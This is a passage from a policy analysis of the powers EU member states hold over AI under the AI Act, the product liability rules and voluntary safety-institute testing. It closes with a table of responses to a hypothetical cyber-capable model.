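National authorities also have powers under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 79* page sets out the steps. A market surveillance authority that has good reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether it complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority bans or restricts it on the national market.

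An authority that ordered a correction on 1 March 2027 could impose a ban from 23 March. Other member states and the Commission would have three months to object, or 30 days if the system broke one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objected, the ban would count as justified. Otherwise, the Commission would decide.

An authority can usually act only against a system that breaks the Act, and few of the Act's duties apply until December 2027. Article 82 fills part of this gap by letting an authority require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous (Springlex, *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*, 2024). It does not cover other systems, and a company could argue that no system is legally "high-risk" until the postponed rules apply.

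The 2026 regulation narrowed national powers further by giving the AI Office sole charge of many systems that companies build on their own models. If a national authority suspects that such a system breaks the Act, it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must reply within four months, either confirming that it will act or explaining why it won't. Organisations that only use these systems remain under national supervision.

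For an example of a member state acting quickly, one has to go back to an older law. In February 2017 Germany's Federal Network Agency, which Zenner names as the country's choice to supervise AI, banned a talking doll called Cayla and advised parents to destroy it. Strangers nearby could connect to the doll's microphone, and German telecoms law prohibits disguised listening devices. The agency did not have to wait for an EU procedure.

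### Who pays for the damage

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal, so member states still set the rules on fault.

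The withdrawal gave member states little extra freedom, since the directive would have allowed national rules more favourable to victims. It did remove the planned common minimum. Victims in Italy can rely on the presumption in that country's 2026 decree, while victims elsewhere may have no equivalent.

Member states may not make their rules on defective products stricter or more lenient than the new Product Liability Directive, because it is a maximum harmonisation measure. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove fault. Courts may presume defectiveness or causation if the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove.

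The Court had interpreted the previous directive, from 1985, in the same way. A Spanish patient, María Victoria González Sánchez, contracted hepatitis C from a blood transfusion and relied on an older Spanish consumer law that was more favourable to her. In 2002 the Court held that the directive had displaced that law where the two overlapped. Claims based on fault or hidden defects remained possible.

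The new directive gives national parliaments one of their few lawful ways to make AI developers more responsible than EU law does. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and an AI developer could easily argue this about behaviour that no test had revealed. A member state may remove this defence for specific categories of product if doing so is proportionate and in the public interest, but it must first send its draft to the Commission and wait up to six months for a non-binding opinion.

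Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damaged property and lost data. A patient hurt when a hospital's computers fail might have a claim, but the hospital would not. Courts award damages years after an accident, although the prospect of paying them may make a company more careful beforehand.

### Safety institutes and voluntary testing

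A government can test a model with the developer's consent even where it has no power to legislate. The UK AI Security Institute has examined models before release under voluntary agreements, and its American counterpart signed similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In early 2025 France set up an institute for AI evaluation and safety, INESIA, by linking existing bodies such as its cybersecurity agency and the research institute Inria.

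Chapter V of the AI Act mostly leaves out models that a company has not released, but national institutes can test these models if the developer agrees. The Commission's exclusive power to enforce Chapter V does not prevent this, because testing by consent is not enforcement.

An agreement in which developers promise to pass a specified test before release must go through the notification standstill. A contract that only gives the institute access to a model probably doesn't have to, because it sets no requirement for the product.

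A developer can refuse to cooperate, or stop when the results are bad. Small countries may also struggle to find people who can do the work. They could share an institute, and the AI Act lets them call on the Commission's Scientific Panel for a fee. An institute that runs few tests of its own could still be useful if its agreements let it pass results to the AI Office, which can demand access to a model once it is on the market.

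### The critical cyber model again

In the earlier scenario, a developer released a model it rated "critical" for cyber capability, and the AI Office would probably have spent the first ninety days asking questions. The table shows what a member state could do during and after those ninety days.

| Power | Who uses it | How fast | Which gap it narrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by agreement | Safety institute | Before release if an agreement exists, otherwise weeks | No duty to submit unreleased models |
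| Public warning, ban on official use | Cybersecurity agency, government | Days | No duty to keep a dangerous model off the market |
| Binding instructions to hospitals, grids and waterworks | NIS2 authority | Days | The same, by protecting the targets |
| Urgent order under the GDPR | Data protection authority | Days, for up to three months | No enforcer yet, but only if the company misuses personal data |
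| Order against another company's product built on the model | Market surveillance authority | An evaluation, then up to 15 working days | No enforcer, if the product breaks the Act |
| Request to act against the developer's own chatbot | Market surveillance authority | A reply within four months | No national power to enforce |
| Prosecution of attackers | Police and prosecutors | Months or years | No duty under the Act on criminals who misuse the model |
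| Claims for damages | Victims and courts | Years | No compensation under the Act |

None of these powers lets a member state stop the model's release. A new national testing law would face the notification standstill and might need a derogation. A state could also try to restrict a specific service on grounds of public security, under the exception France used against pornography sites. The developer would argue that only the Commission may supervise the model.

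Member states can help most quickly by protecting the targets of attacks. On the first day, a cybersecurity agency could tell hospitals which systems to disconnect or update first. If a national institute had tested the model a month earlier, the agency would know what kinds of flaw the model finds most easily and could give better instructions. Attackers would still have the model, but they would have fewer flaws to exploit. This would probably protect a bank in Vienna more than withdrawing the model from the EU market would.

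These steps depend on preparation, because agencies can give binding instructions only under laws that their parliaments have already passed. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 for failing to report that they had fully done so.
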